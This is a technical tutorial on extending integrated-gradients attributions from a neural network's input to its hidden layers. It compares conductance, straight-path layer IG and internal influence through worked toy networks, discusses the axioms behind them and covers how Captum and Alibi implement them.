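# Comparing Integrated-Gradients Attributions Across the Input and Hidden Layers of a Neural Network

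## What integrated gradients measures at the input and at a hidden layer

Integrated gradients (IG) explains a single prediction of a neural network. It takes the change in the network's output between a reference input and the actual input, and divides that change among the numbers that make up the input, so that each colour value of a pixel or coordinate of a word embedding gets a signed share. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method and applied it to image, text and chemistry networks. The same calculation works on the numbers at a hidden layer, but the shares there often look quite different from those at the input. They may be several times larger, or mostly negative. Interpreting these differences requires knowing what IG measures at each layer.

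### Network, target and baseline

A feedforward network is a chain of functions. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* on artint.info writes it as $f(x) = f_n(\ldots f_2(f_1(x)))$, where each function, or layer, turns one list of numbers into another. The last layer produces the output, and the layers before it are hidden. Each number a hidden layer produces is a hidden unit, and the unit's value on a particular input is its activation. A typical layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope is 1 above zero and 0 below. The slope is undefined at zero, and the textbook uses 0 there by convention.

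An input feature is one number that the network receives. In a colour image, each pixel has three colour values and each value is a feature, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features.

IG explains one output number at a time, called the target. A classifier produces a score for every class, so the user has to choose the target, which can be the predicted class's score before the network turns it into a probability (the logit), the probability itself, or some combination of outputs. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) calls this choice the "quantity of interest". One of its examples is the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible". With that target, the most influential unit responded to the region around the car's hard top, whereas the most influential unit for the "sports car" score alone responded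 to the wheel and the side of the car. The gradient of the target lists the rate at which the target changes as each feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed.

The baseline is the reference input, and it represents the absence of the features being credited. Sundararajan and colleagues justify it by the way people assign blame, which is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. They use a black image for image networks and an all-zero embedding for text, and recommend checking that the target score is close to zero there. The baseline should also carry no signal. A photograph of a microscope with a tiny adversarial change can have a zero score for "elephant", but attributions measured from it would partly reflect the altered photograph. Even a black image has a drawback, since any feature with the same value in the baseline and the input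 gets an attribution of exactly zero. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, give the example of a network that recognises a blackbird, where the black pixels may be the important ones.

### The formula

Multiplying each feature by the gradient at the input gives exactly the right attributions for a linear model, but it can fail badly for a deep network. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a post on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog by the inventors of IG, describes an image classifier that gives a photograph of a fireboat a probability of 0.999961 for the correct label. The products of gradient and pixel value add up to only 0.000046, because the score has levelled off near 1 and small changes to the pixels hardly move it. When the inventors scaled the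 image's brightness up from black, the score jumped early and went flat once brightness passed about 20% of the original, so the gradients that could explain the prediction are those of the dark images.

IG therefore collects gradients all the way from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. For feature $i$ and target $F$,

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

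The expression $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ is a point on the straight line from the baseline, at $\alpha = 0$, to the actual input, at $\alpha = 1$. The partial derivative is the rate at which the target changes with feature $i$ at that point, and the integral averages this rate over the line. The factor in front is the change in the feature from the baseline to the input. Multiplying the average rate by this change gives an amount in the units of the target. If the target is a logit, every attribution is in logits, whatever units the features had.

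Sundararajan and colleagues compare gradient times input with integrated gradients on the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At the input $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so gradient times input gives an attribution of 0. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along the line from the baseline $x = 0$ to the input. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the full change in $f$.

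In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum. The slides of Stanford CS224u list five steps: generate the values of $\alpha$, interpolate the inputs, compute a gradient at each, average the gradients, and scale by the difference between input and baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. The sum converges more slowly when the function has kinks. The documentation page *Integrated Gradients* from Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, gives an example with a small two-input ReLU network, where 100 points produce attributions of 3.3428 and −1.3371. The exact values, calculated by hand, are 10/3 and −4/3.

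### Why the attributions add up

The property that makes IG attractive for accounting is completeness: the attributions sum to the target at the input minus the target at the baseline. The proof is short. Follow the target along the line and call it $\varphi(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$, a function of the single number $\alpha$. By the chain rule its slope is

$$\varphi'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

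Integrate both sides from 0 to 1. On the right, each term of the sum becomes $\mathrm{IG}_i(x)$. On the left, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives $\varphi(1) - \varphi(0)$, which is $F(x) - F(x')$. So

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

The result doubles as a test of the numerical sum. If the attributions miss $F(x) - F(x')$ by much, the calculation needs more points.

Completeness determines the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the variables. A discussion on the PyTorch forum, *Manually calculating integrated gradient*, illustrates this with $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$ and a move from (0, 1) to (1, 0), where $F$ is 0 at both ends. If $x_1$ is raised before $x_2$ is lowered, the attributions to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and −1. If $x_2$ is lowered first, both are 0. The straight line gives ½ and −½. All three pairs sum to zero, as completeness requires.

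The straight-line path is a sensible convention, and the individual attributions depend on it. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only methods that add up gradients along a path satisfy completeness and three other axioms, and that the straight line is the only path that treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the first of these claims is false as stated. It relies on a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, which assumes that costs never fall as demand grows and that nobody's share is negative. Neither assumption holds for neural networks. They restore a version of the claim by adding an axiom that no feature gets a negative attribution if the target never decreases as features move from baseline to input. They also cite work by Lerma and Lucas showing that other workable single-path methods satisfy the original axioms, although these methods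 are less simple than IG.

### The same calculation at a hidden layer

To apply IG inside the network, cut the chain at a hidden layer and write

$$F(x) = g(h(x)),$$

where $h$ is everything up to and including that layer and $g$ is everything after it. The vector $h(x)$ holds the layer's activations. Leino and colleagues call such a cut a slice, and Lundstrom and colleagues use the same decomposition. Now treat $g$ as the network and $h(x)$ as its input. The natural baseline is $h(x')$, the activations that the original baseline produces, and the attribution of hidden unit $j$ is

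$$\big(h_j(x) - h_j(x')\big)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial h_j}\Big(h(x') + \alpha\big(h(x) - h(x')\big)\Big)\,d\alpha .$$

This is straight-path layer IG, which Captum offers as "Layer Integrated Gradients" and describes in its *Algorithm Descriptions*. The proof of completeness still holds with $g$ in place of $F$, so the hidden attributions sum to $g(h(x)) - g(h(x'))$, which equals $F(x) - F(x')$, the total at the input. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) presents an alternative called conductance, which has the same total at any single hidden layer.

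A network small enough to check by hand makes this concrete. It has two input features and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad F = 3h_1 - 2h_2 .$$

The input is (2, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). At the baseline, both hidden units and $F$ are 0. At the input, $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 1$, so $F = 9 - 2 = 7$. The target rises by 7, so the input attributions and the hidden-layer attributions must each sum to 7.

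The line from baseline to input consists of the points $(2\alpha, \alpha)$. When $\alpha > 0$, both $x_1 + x_2 = 3\alpha$ and $x_1 - x_2 = \alpha$ are positive, so each ReLU returns its argument unchanged. The function is then $F = 3(x_1 + x_2) - 2(x_1 - x_2) = x_1 + 5x_2$, and its gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and 5 for $x_2$. Neither ReLU is differentiable at $\alpha = 0$, but a single point does not affect the integral. At the hidden layer, $g = 3h_1 - 2h_2$ is linear, so its gradient is 3 for $h_1$ and −2 for $h_2$ everywhere.

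| Quantity | At baseline | At input | Change | Average gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| $h_1$ | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |

Because the gradients are constant here, gradient times input would have given the same answers. Averaging matters if the network and input stay the same but the baseline moves to (0, 1), where $F = 3$, leaving only 4 units of change to explain. Now $h_2$ stays at zero until halfway along the line, so the gradient for $x_1$ is 3 on the first half and 1 on the second. The average is 2, and $x_1$ gets $2 \times 2 = 4$. Feature $x_2$ doesn't move, so it gets 0, although it had the larger share with the previous baseline. The hidden units get 6 and −2.

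The example also shows a gap in the usual statement of completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues require the function to be continuous and to have gradients almost everywhere. Lundstrom and colleagues require gradients almost everywhere on the path, which is stricter. A line has no volume in the input space, so a function can have gradients almost everywhere and still have a kink along the whole line. In this network, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along such a kink, because $x_1 - x_2$ is zero at every point on it. If the software uses a slope of 0 for ReLU at zero, the inputs receive attributions of 3 and 3. With a slope of 1, they would receive 1 and 5. Both pairs sum to 6, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the problem. Exact ties like this are probably rare with real-valued data, but they are easy to produce in toy examples and with inputs that contain many zeros.

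### Two lists with one total

For the original baseline of (0, 0), the inputs have attributions of 2 and 5, and the hidden units have attributions of 9 and −2. Both pairs sum to 7, the change in the output. Inputs can also have negative attributions. For example, another two-input ReLU network in Sundararajan and colleagues' paper has input attributions of 1.5 and −0.5. The hidden unit's attribution of 9 may seem odd at first because it is larger than the entire change in the output.

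How to interpret these attributions depends on which comparison one wants to make. The simplest is between the layers' totals, here 7 and 7, to check whether both calculations explain the same change. A more tempting comparison is between a unit and a pixel, where attributions of 9 and 5 would suggest that $h_1$ matters more than $x_2$. One can also compare how the credit is spread over each layer. Dhamdhere and colleagues report that 5 to 10 of the 5,484 filters in an image classifier (a filter is a pattern detector that the network applies across the whole image) account for its decision on any given picture, which raises the question of whether the input attributions are as concentrated. In the small network, the absolute values of the attributions sum to 7 at the input and 11 at the hidden layer, so the total amount of credit being spread also differs.

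In a careful comparison, the analyst first chooses a hidden-layer method and makes the layer totals agree, then works out why individual values still differ and which input features affect each hidden unit. It makes sense to normalise (rescale) the values and plot them on a common scale only after these steps. The last step is to change the network's activations directly and check whether the output changes as expected from the attributions.

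## Choosing how to extend integrated gradients to a hidden layer

When IG runs at the input, every feature moves from its baseline value to its actual value at a steady rate, but hidden activations usually change unevenly. A ReLU can stay at zero for the first half of the line and then start to rise, as $h_2$ does in the small network when the baseline is (0, 1). An analyst who extends IG to a hidden layer has to choose whether to use the path the activations actually take or a straight line between their end values, and whether to multiply the gradients by the change in activation. Published methods and software libraries make these choices differently, and the resulting attributions can differ in size and even in sign.

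### Three definitions

Let $\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$ be the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the input line. As before, we split the network into $F(x) = g(h(x))$.

Straight-path layer IG, defined in the previous section, multiplies the change in unit $j$'s activation by the average gradient along the straight line from $h(x')$ to $h(x)$. We call the result $S_j$.

Conductance starts from the input attributions instead. By the chain rule, the effect of feature $x_i$ on the target is a sum over hidden units, with one term for each unit that the effect passes through. Dhamdhere and colleagues keep only the term for unit $j$ and add up over the features:

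$$C_j = \sum_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial h_j}\big(h(\gamma(\alpha))\big)\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\,(x_i - x'_i)\,d\alpha .$$

Without the outer sum, the formula gives the part of one feature's attribution that flows through the unit. The conductance of a group of units, such as all the units of one convolutional filter, is the sum of the conductances of its members.

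Internal influence, which Leino and colleagues proposed, is the average gradient at the unit while the input moves along its line:

$$I_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial h_j}\big(h(\gamma(\alpha))\big)\,d\alpha .$$

For the small network with baseline (0, 0), conductance gives the same 9 and −2 as straight-path layer IG. Internal influence gives 3 and −2, which are the output weights. These attributions add up to 1, although the target changes by 7.

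### Conductance is IG along a curved path

The formula for conductance contains the derivative of every hidden unit with respect to every input feature, which would take a lot of computation to evaluate directly. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that conductance can be computed without these derivatives.

The factor $x_i - x'_i$ is the rate at which feature $i$ changes with $\alpha$. Move the sum over features inside the integral. The gradient of $g$ with respect to $h_j$ doesn't depend on $i$, so it comes out of the sum:

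$$C_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial h_j}\big(h(\gamma(\alpha))\big)\left[\sum_i \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\,(x_i - x'_i)\right]d\alpha .$$

The bracket adds up, over all features, how fast the feature moves times how strongly the unit responds to it. By the chain rule, that is the total rate at which the unit's activation changes along the input line. So

$$C_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial h_j}\big(h(\gamma(\alpha))\big)\,\frac{d\,h_j(\gamma(\alpha))}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

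A hidden unit's conductance is the gradient of the output with respect to the unit times the step in its activation, added up along the path $h(\gamma(\alpha))$, where $\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$. Conductance is therefore IG at the hidden layer, except that the activations follow the curve that the straight input path produces. When we sum over all units in the layer, the integrand becomes the rate of change of $g(h(\gamma(\alpha)))$, which integrates to $F(x) - F(x')$, so completeness holds for the same reason as at the input.

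The derivation also shows when the choice of path makes no difference. If all the activations change in proportion to one another, the curve is a straight line and the two methods agree. They also agree if $g$ is a weighted sum of the activations, because its gradient is then the same everywhere. Each unit's attribution is then its weight times its change in activation, which Dhamdhere and colleagues treat as a sanity check on any method. In many classifiers, each logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, so the methods agree at that layer when the target is a logit. If the target is a probability, converting logits to probabilities makes $g$ nonlinear, and the methods can differ.

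The small network needs one more ReLU before they come apart. Let the target be

$$T = \mathrm{ReLU}(3h_1 - 2h_2 - 5),$$

with input (2, 1) and baseline (0, 1). The expression inside the ReLU is −2 at the baseline and 2 at the input, so $T$ rises from 0 to 2. Only $x_1$ moves. As it goes from 0 to 2, $h_1$ rises steadily from 1 to 3, while $h_2$ stays at 0 until halfway and then rises to 1.

On the actual path, the outer ReLU switches on when $h_1$ reaches 5/3, a third of the way along. $h_1$ then rises by another 4/3 while the output's gradient with respect to it is 3, so its conductance is 4. $h_2$ rises only after the switch, when its gradient is −2, so its conductance is −2. On the straight hidden path, $h_2$ rises from the beginning, which lowers the ReLU's input and delays the switch until halfway.

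| Method | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Straight-path layer IG | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Internal influence | 2 | −4/3 | 2/3 |

Both methods that satisfy completeness give attributions that sum to 2, but they use different paths through the hidden activations. The straight path passes through activation pairs such as (2, ½) that never occur as the input moves from baseline to (2, 1). This mismatch can be greater in a large network. A layer with many more units than the input has features can't produce most combinations of activations, whatever the input, so the straight-path method may measure gradients at activations the network never produces. IG at the input has a milder form of the same problem, because half-darkened photographs are unusual inputs.

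### The step algorithm

In code, conductance needs only activations and gradients at the layer itself. Shrikumar and colleagues place $n + 1$ evenly spaced points $x^{(0)}, \ldots, x^{(n)}$ on the line from baseline to input. At each point they run the network, record the unit's activation and compute the gradient of the target with respect to it. They multiply the gradient by the change in activation since the previous point, then add the products:

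$$C_j \approx \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\big(x^{(k)}\big)\,\Big(h_j\big(x^{(k)}\big) - h_j\big(x^{(k-1)}\big)\Big).$$

One backward pass per point gives the gradients for every unit in the layer. Here is the calculation for $T$ with four steps:

| $\alpha$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $3h_1 - 2h_2$ | Gradient at $h_1$ | Gradient at $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
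| ¼ | 1.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ | 2 | 0 | 6 | 3 | −2 |
| ¾ | 2.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 3 | −2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | −2 |

Each step raises $h_1$ by 0.5, so its estimated conductance is 0.5 × (0 + 3 + 3 + 3) = 4.5. For $h_2$, the last two steps give 0.5 × (−2 − 2) = −2. The exact values are 4 and −2. The error for $h_1$ comes from the step in which the outer ReLU switches on, because the formula applies the gradient at the end of that step to the whole step. Using the gradient at the start of each step gives 3 for $h_1$, which is too low. With 100 steps, the estimates for $h_1$ are 4.02 using end-of-step gradients and 3.96 using start-of-step gradients.

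This algorithm computes conductance in about the same time as ordinary IG. Dhamdhere and colleagues' earlier method, which added gradient operators to TensorFlow, scaled so poorly that they limited one of their experiments to 100 images. The time needed still isn't negligible. In a test on a digit classifier, Shrikumar and colleagues measured 564 seconds with 10 steps and 1,083 seconds with 100, and noted that better batching would help. DeepLIFT, an older method that propagates differences from a baseline backwards through the network, took about 15 seconds. It is faster because it uses rules for each kind of layer, but as a result, two networks that compute the same function can get different attributions.

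The formula for Shrikumar and colleagues' "Neuron Integrated Gradients" follows the curved path and equals conductance. The name is confusing because it sounds like straight-path layer IG, and Dhamdhere and colleagues, in a remark in the later conference version of their paper, do cite it for the idea of treating the hidden layer as the input. They also say there that the hidden-layer approach takes less computation because it needs a single backward pass per step, but conductance computed with the step algorithm has the same advantage.

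### The sign of internal influence

Internal influence uses the same gradients as conductance but leaves out the change in activation. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that it can therefore have the wrong sign, using a network with one input and one hidden unit, $f(x) = -x$ followed by $g(y) = y$. As the input goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. The hidden unit is the only unit in its layer, so it should account for the whole fall. Its conductance and straight-path attribution are both −1, but its internal influence is +1 because the gradient of $g$ is 1 everywhere.

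The value +1 correctly indicates that raising the hidden unit would raise the output. But the unit went down, so +1 has the wrong sign as an explanation of why the output changed. Dhamdhere and colleagues report that such sign errors also occur in real networks, including a sentiment classifier they studied.

Internal influence also has different units: for a logit target, it is in logits per unit of activation, whereas conductance is in logits. Doubling a hidden unit's activations and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged but halves the unit's internal influence. Conductance and straight-path layer IG stay the same, because the larger change in activation cancels the smaller gradient.

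Multiplying the gradient at the actual input by the activation restores the units, but the products need not sum to the change in the target. For $T$, they are 3 × 3 = 9 and −2 × 1 = −2, which sum to 7, although the target rose by only 2. Dhamdhere and colleagues also warn about this kind of overshoot, using the function $\max(y - 1, 0)$. Their printed example uses an input just below 1, where the gradient and the product are both 0. The overshoot they describe occurs just above 1. At $y = 1.01$, the product is 1.01 but the output is only 0.01.

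### Keeping the hidden layer consistent with the input

Completeness rules out internal influence but can't decide between conductance and straight-path layer IG. The version of their paper that Dhamdhere and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2019 tries to settle the choice with four axioms:

1. Linearity: if $g$ is a weighted sum of two functions, the hidden attributions for $g$ are the same weighted sum of the attributions for those functions.
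2. Insensitivity: a unit that never affects $g$ gets zero.
3. Completeness: the layer's attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$.
4. Partition consistency: suppose the features fall into groups $P_1, \ldots, P_k$ and the hidden units into groups $Q_1, \ldots, Q_k$, and every unit in $Q_m$ depends only on features in $P_m$. Then the attributions in $Q_m$ have the same sum as those in $P_m$.

Their first theorem is that any method satisfying linearity, insensitivity and completeness must be a path method or a weighted average of path methods. The path through the hidden layer may depend on the input, the baseline and $h$, but not on $g$. The proof covers functions on a finite grid, which are combinations of simple step functions, so linearity reduces the problem to these step functions. Completeness then makes the weights behave like a flow from baseline to input, which can be split into paths. They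 leave out the continuous case, which they say would need heavy mathematics with little practical relevance.

Both the straight line and the curve $h(\gamma(\alpha))$ qualify under this theorem, but the partition consistency axiom distinguishes them. The idea behind the axiom is that if $y_1$ depends only on $x_1$, and $x_1$ can affect the output only through $y_1$, the two variables are stages of one channel and should get the same credit.

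The paper's test case is $F = x_1 x_2$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). At the input layer, both gradients equal $\alpha$ at the point $(\alpha, \alpha)$, so each feature gets ½. Now insert a hidden layer that squares one of the features:

$$y_1 = x_1^2, \qquad y_2 = x_2, \qquad g(y) = \sqrt{y_1}\,y_2 .$$

The network still computes $x_1 x_2$, and each hidden unit has one feature of its own. Partition consistency therefore requires ½ for each unit.

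For conductance, the activations follow the curve $(\alpha^2, \alpha)$. The gradient with respect to $y_1$ is $y_2 / (2\sqrt{y_1})$, which equals ½ along the curve. Since $y_1$ rises by 1, its attribution is ½. The gradient with respect to $y_2$ is $\sqrt{y_1} = \alpha$, and $y_2$ rises steadily from 0 to 1, so its attribution is also ½.

For straight-path layer IG, the activations follow the line $(t, t)$. Then

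$$S_1 = \int_0^1 \frac{t}{2\sqrt{t}}\,dt = \frac{1}{3}, \qquad S_2 = \int_0^1 \sqrt{t}\,dt = \frac{2}{3}.$$

The total is still 1, but the division is wrong by the standard of the input. The straight path $(t, t)$ through the hidden layer corresponds to the curved path $(\sqrt{t}, t)$ through the input. Along that path, much of the increase in $x_1$ happens while $x_2$ is still small, so it adds little to the product.

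The published proof gives 2/3 for $y_1$. It appears to have dropped the factor of ½ in the derivative of $\sqrt{y_1}$. That value violates completeness, since 2/3 for each unit would add up to 4/3 instead of 1. The conclusion still holds, because the correct value, 1/3, also differs from ½. Nor does it depend on the point $y_1 = 0$, where $g$ has no derivative. With baseline (1, 1) and input (2, 2), everything is smooth and the target rises by 3. The features get 3/2 each, while straight-path layer IG gives the hidden units 13/9 and 14/9.

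The size of the discrepancy depends on an arbitrary choice of powers. Dhamdhere and colleagues use general powers in the example, $y_1 = x_1^p$ and $y_2 = x_2^q$, which $g$ then undoes. The integral gives $y_1$ a straight-path share of $q/(p+q)$. With $p = 9$ and $q = 1$, the share falls to 1/10, though the network still computes the product of the same two numbers.

In an ordinary ReLU layer, straight-path layer IG can similarly give different results depending on whether an analyst measures the units just before or just after their ReLUs. For the target $T$ above, it gives 4 and −2 before the ReLUs and 3 and −1 after them. Conductance gives 4 and −2 in both places. The two methods agree before the ReLUs because the units' values there, $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, move in straight lines when the input does.

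### Why the path has to depend on the layers below

A hidden-layer method is oblivious if it chooses its path without regard to $h$, the part of the network below the layer. The second theorem in the ICLR version generalises the example, stating that no oblivious method with a single path satisfies partition consistency when the input attributions come from IG.

The published proof first takes $h$ to be the identity. Partition consistency then forces the hidden attributions to equal IG for every $g$, and the proof uses the uniqueness of IG among single-path methods to conclude that the hidden path must be the straight line. The proof then shows that the straight line fails on $x_1 x_2$.

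The appeal to uniqueness is weak, because the single-path methods that Lundstrom and colleagues cite from Lerma and Lucas satisfy the same axioms as IG. The theorem can be proved without that appeal. Suppose two networks share the same upper part, $g(y) = \sqrt{y_1}\,y_2$, and the same hidden activations, (0, 0) at the baseline and (1, 1) at the input, but $h$ copies both features in one network and squares the first feature in the other. IG at the input gives 1/3 and 2/3 in the copying network, and 1/2 and 1/2 in the squaring network. Partition consistency requires the attributions to the hidden units to match these numbers. An oblivious method uses only $g$ and the hidden activations, which are identical in the two networks, so it must give both the same attributions and be wrong about at least one. This argument also covers averages over several paths, so the result is a little stronger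 than the published one.

Conductance satisfies partition consistency because its path comes from $h$. Dhamdhere and colleagues omit the proof, which is short. Features outside $P_m$ contribute nothing to the total conductance of the units in $Q_m$, because those units don't respond to them. For a feature inside $P_m$, only the units in $Q_m$ respond, so their chain-rule terms add up to the feature's full IG attribution. The total conductance of the units in $Q_m$ therefore equals the total IG attribution of the features in $P_m$.

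### What remains unproved

These arguments don't show that conductance is the only acceptable method. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that linearity, insensitivity and completeness don't rule out oblivious paths, that partition consistency applies only to certain networks, and that proving uniqueness would require another axiom. They call coupling the hidden path to the input line "arguably the most natural" choice.

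The restriction to certain networks makes partition consistency much less useful in practice. In the small network, both hidden units depend on both features, so there is only one group on each side and partition consistency requires nothing beyond completeness. Most layers of a trained image or language model are equally mixed. The axiom adds a requirement mainly in early layers that process parts of the input separately, or in networks with separate branches. For a mixed layer, the case for conductance is an argument by analogy. If a method's results conflict with the input attributions where the two can be compared, the method is less trustworthy in layers where no comparison is possible.

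The dispute over the uniqueness of IG affects conductance in a second way. Lundstrom and colleagues' counterexample to the original claim uses a path that isn't monotone, meaning that at least one variable reverses direction along it. Attributing along this path satisfies the original axioms but can give a negative attribution for a function that never decreases. They found that two later uniqueness claims for path methods and IG fail in the same way. They leave open the conjecture that the axioms force a method to be some average of paths, monotone or not. This conjecture is close to the continuous case that Dhamdhere and colleagues set aside.

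Lundstrom and colleagues restore the claim with an axiom that bans negative attributions when the target never decreases. This axiom would exclude conductance at a hidden layer. They note that activations can rise and fall while the input moves in a straight line, so the path of conductance need not be monotone, and they take this as a sign that non-monotone paths are useful.

An example with one input shows the trade-off. Let $h_1 = x(1 - x)$, $h_2 = x$ and $F = h_1 h_2$, and move $x$ from 0 to 1. Unit $h_1$ rises to ¼ and returns to 0, and $F$ is 0 at both ends. Straight-path layer IG gives both units 0. Conductance gives 1/6 to $h_2$ and −1/6 to $h_1$, because $h_1$ rises while $h_2$ is small and falls while $h_2$ is large. These values reasonably describe what happens along the path, but someone who only wants to compare the endpoints will find it strange that $h_1$, which has the same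 activation at both, gets a nonzero attribution.

### What Captum and Alibi compute

Software libraries use similar names for different quantities, so it helps to check the source code. In Captum, `LayerIntegratedGradients` computes straight-path layer IG. Setting `multiply_by_inputs` to false removes the activation-change factor and leaves the average gradient along the straight line between the hidden activations. The result resembles internal influence but can differ from it because the path is different. For $T$, it gives 1.5 and −1, while internal influence gives 2 and −4/3.

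Captum's `LayerConductance` computes conductance with the step algorithm, but it multiplies each change in activation by the gradient at the start of the step, where Shrikumar and colleagues use the gradient at the end. By default it takes 50 steps between 51 points, placed by a standard integration rule called Gauss–Legendre. These points all lie strictly inside the interval, so the sum misses a little over 0.05% of the path at each end. On the small network with baseline (0, 0), that lowers the total from 7 to about 6.99. This is usually harmless, but it means the sum may be slightly off even when every gradient is constant.

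As Captum's code confirms, `InternalInfluence` averages the layer's gradients along the input line but does not multiply them by the change in activation. Captum's documentation page *Layer Attribution* calls this "similar to applying integrated gradients and taking the layer as input". That description is loose, because integrated gradients applied to the layer would follow a straight line between activations and include the multiplication. `LayerIntegratedGradients` and `LayerConductance` can return a convergence delta, the gap between the sum of the attributions and the actual change in the target. `InternalInfluence` cannot, because its values are not expected to sum to that change.

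Alibi, an explanation library from the company Seldon, has an IG class for TensorFlow and Keras models. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.integrated_gradients* shows that when the user passes a layer, the class follows the same procedure as Captum's `LayerIntegratedGradients`. It computes the layer's activations for the input and the baseline, draws a straight line between those activations, and averages the gradients along it. The class has no option for conductance.

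The two libraries still differ in which input they run the model on while they replace the layer's activations. Captum uses the actual input, and Alibi uses zeros. This makes no difference in a plain chain of layers, because everything passes through the replaced activations, but it matters when some route bypasses the layer. For example, if $F = h \cdot x$ with $h = x$, baseline 0 and input 1, then $x$ reaches the output both through $h$ and directly. Captum's straight-path attribution for $h$ is 1 and Alibi's is 0. Captum's `LayerConductance` approaches ½, because it evaluates the whole network at each point on the line from the baseline to the input.

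### Which one to use

Conductance is the best default for comparing a hidden layer with IG at the input. It splits up the same input attributions, stays consistent with them wherever the network has separate channels, and can be broken down by input feature. It also gives the same result before and after a ReLU, so the analyst doesn't have to choose arbitrarily between the two.

Straight-path layer IG suits questions about the upper part of the network alone. It is useful when an analyst has stored activations but no access to the layers below, or wants any two inputs with the same activations to get the same explanation. Conductance can give such inputs different explanations, as the copying and squaring networks show.

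If a text model receives words as index numbers, the line between a baseline word and an actual one has no meaning, so conductance can't start from the indices. Seldon's *IntegratedGradients* documentation recommends applying the layer option to the embedding layer, which turns each word into a list of numbers. The embedding coordinates then serve as the input features, and an analyst can compute conductance for later layers along the line between the baseline and actual embeddings.

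Internal influence is useful for finding which units the target is most sensitive to, provided that the analyst keeps its values separate from attributions. A bar chart that shows it beside input IG compares slopes with amounts of change in the target.

When the target is a logit and only a linear layer follows the chosen units, straight-path layer IG and conductance give the same attributions, so the choice can rest on compute or convenience. In other cases, it's worth computing both on a few examples. If they rank the units very differently, the ranking depends on the path, and any claim about a single unit's importance should name the method used.

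## Making the layer totals agree before comparing anything

In the small network with baseline (0, 0), the attributions sum to 7 at both the input and the hidden layer. In a real network, the two totals often disagree on the first attempt, usually because the two runs used different targets or baselines, part of the signal bypasses the hidden layer, or the numerical sum has too few steps. It makes sense to check the number of steps last, because adding steps can't fix the other problems.

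### Use the same target

Suppose a network's logit rises from 0 at the baseline to 4 at the input. Attributions for the logit sum to 4. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns the logit into a probability, which rises from 0.50 to 0.98, so attributions for the probability sum to 0.48. If an analyst explains the logit at the input layer and the probability at the hidden layer, the totals differ by a factor of about eight solely because the analyst explained different outputs.

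Multiplying the smaller list by 4/0.48 would equalise the totals but not the individual values. Let the logit be

$$z = 4\min(x_1, \tfrac12) + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - \tfrac12),$$

and move both features from 0 to 1. Feature $x_1$ raises the logit from 0 to 2 on the first half of the line, and $x_2$ raises it from 2 to 4 on the second half, so each gets an attribution of 2. For the probability, $x_1$ gets 0.38 and $x_2$ gets 0.10.

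The split changes because the gradient of the probability $p$ is the gradient of the logit times $p(1-p)$. This factor falls from 0.25 at a logit of 0 to 0.018 at a logit of 4, so logit changes late in the path add little to the attributions. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) derive the same factor for softmax, which turns several class logits into probabilities, in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*. With softmax, the probability also depends on the other classes' logits, so a unit can get credit for lowering another class's logit.

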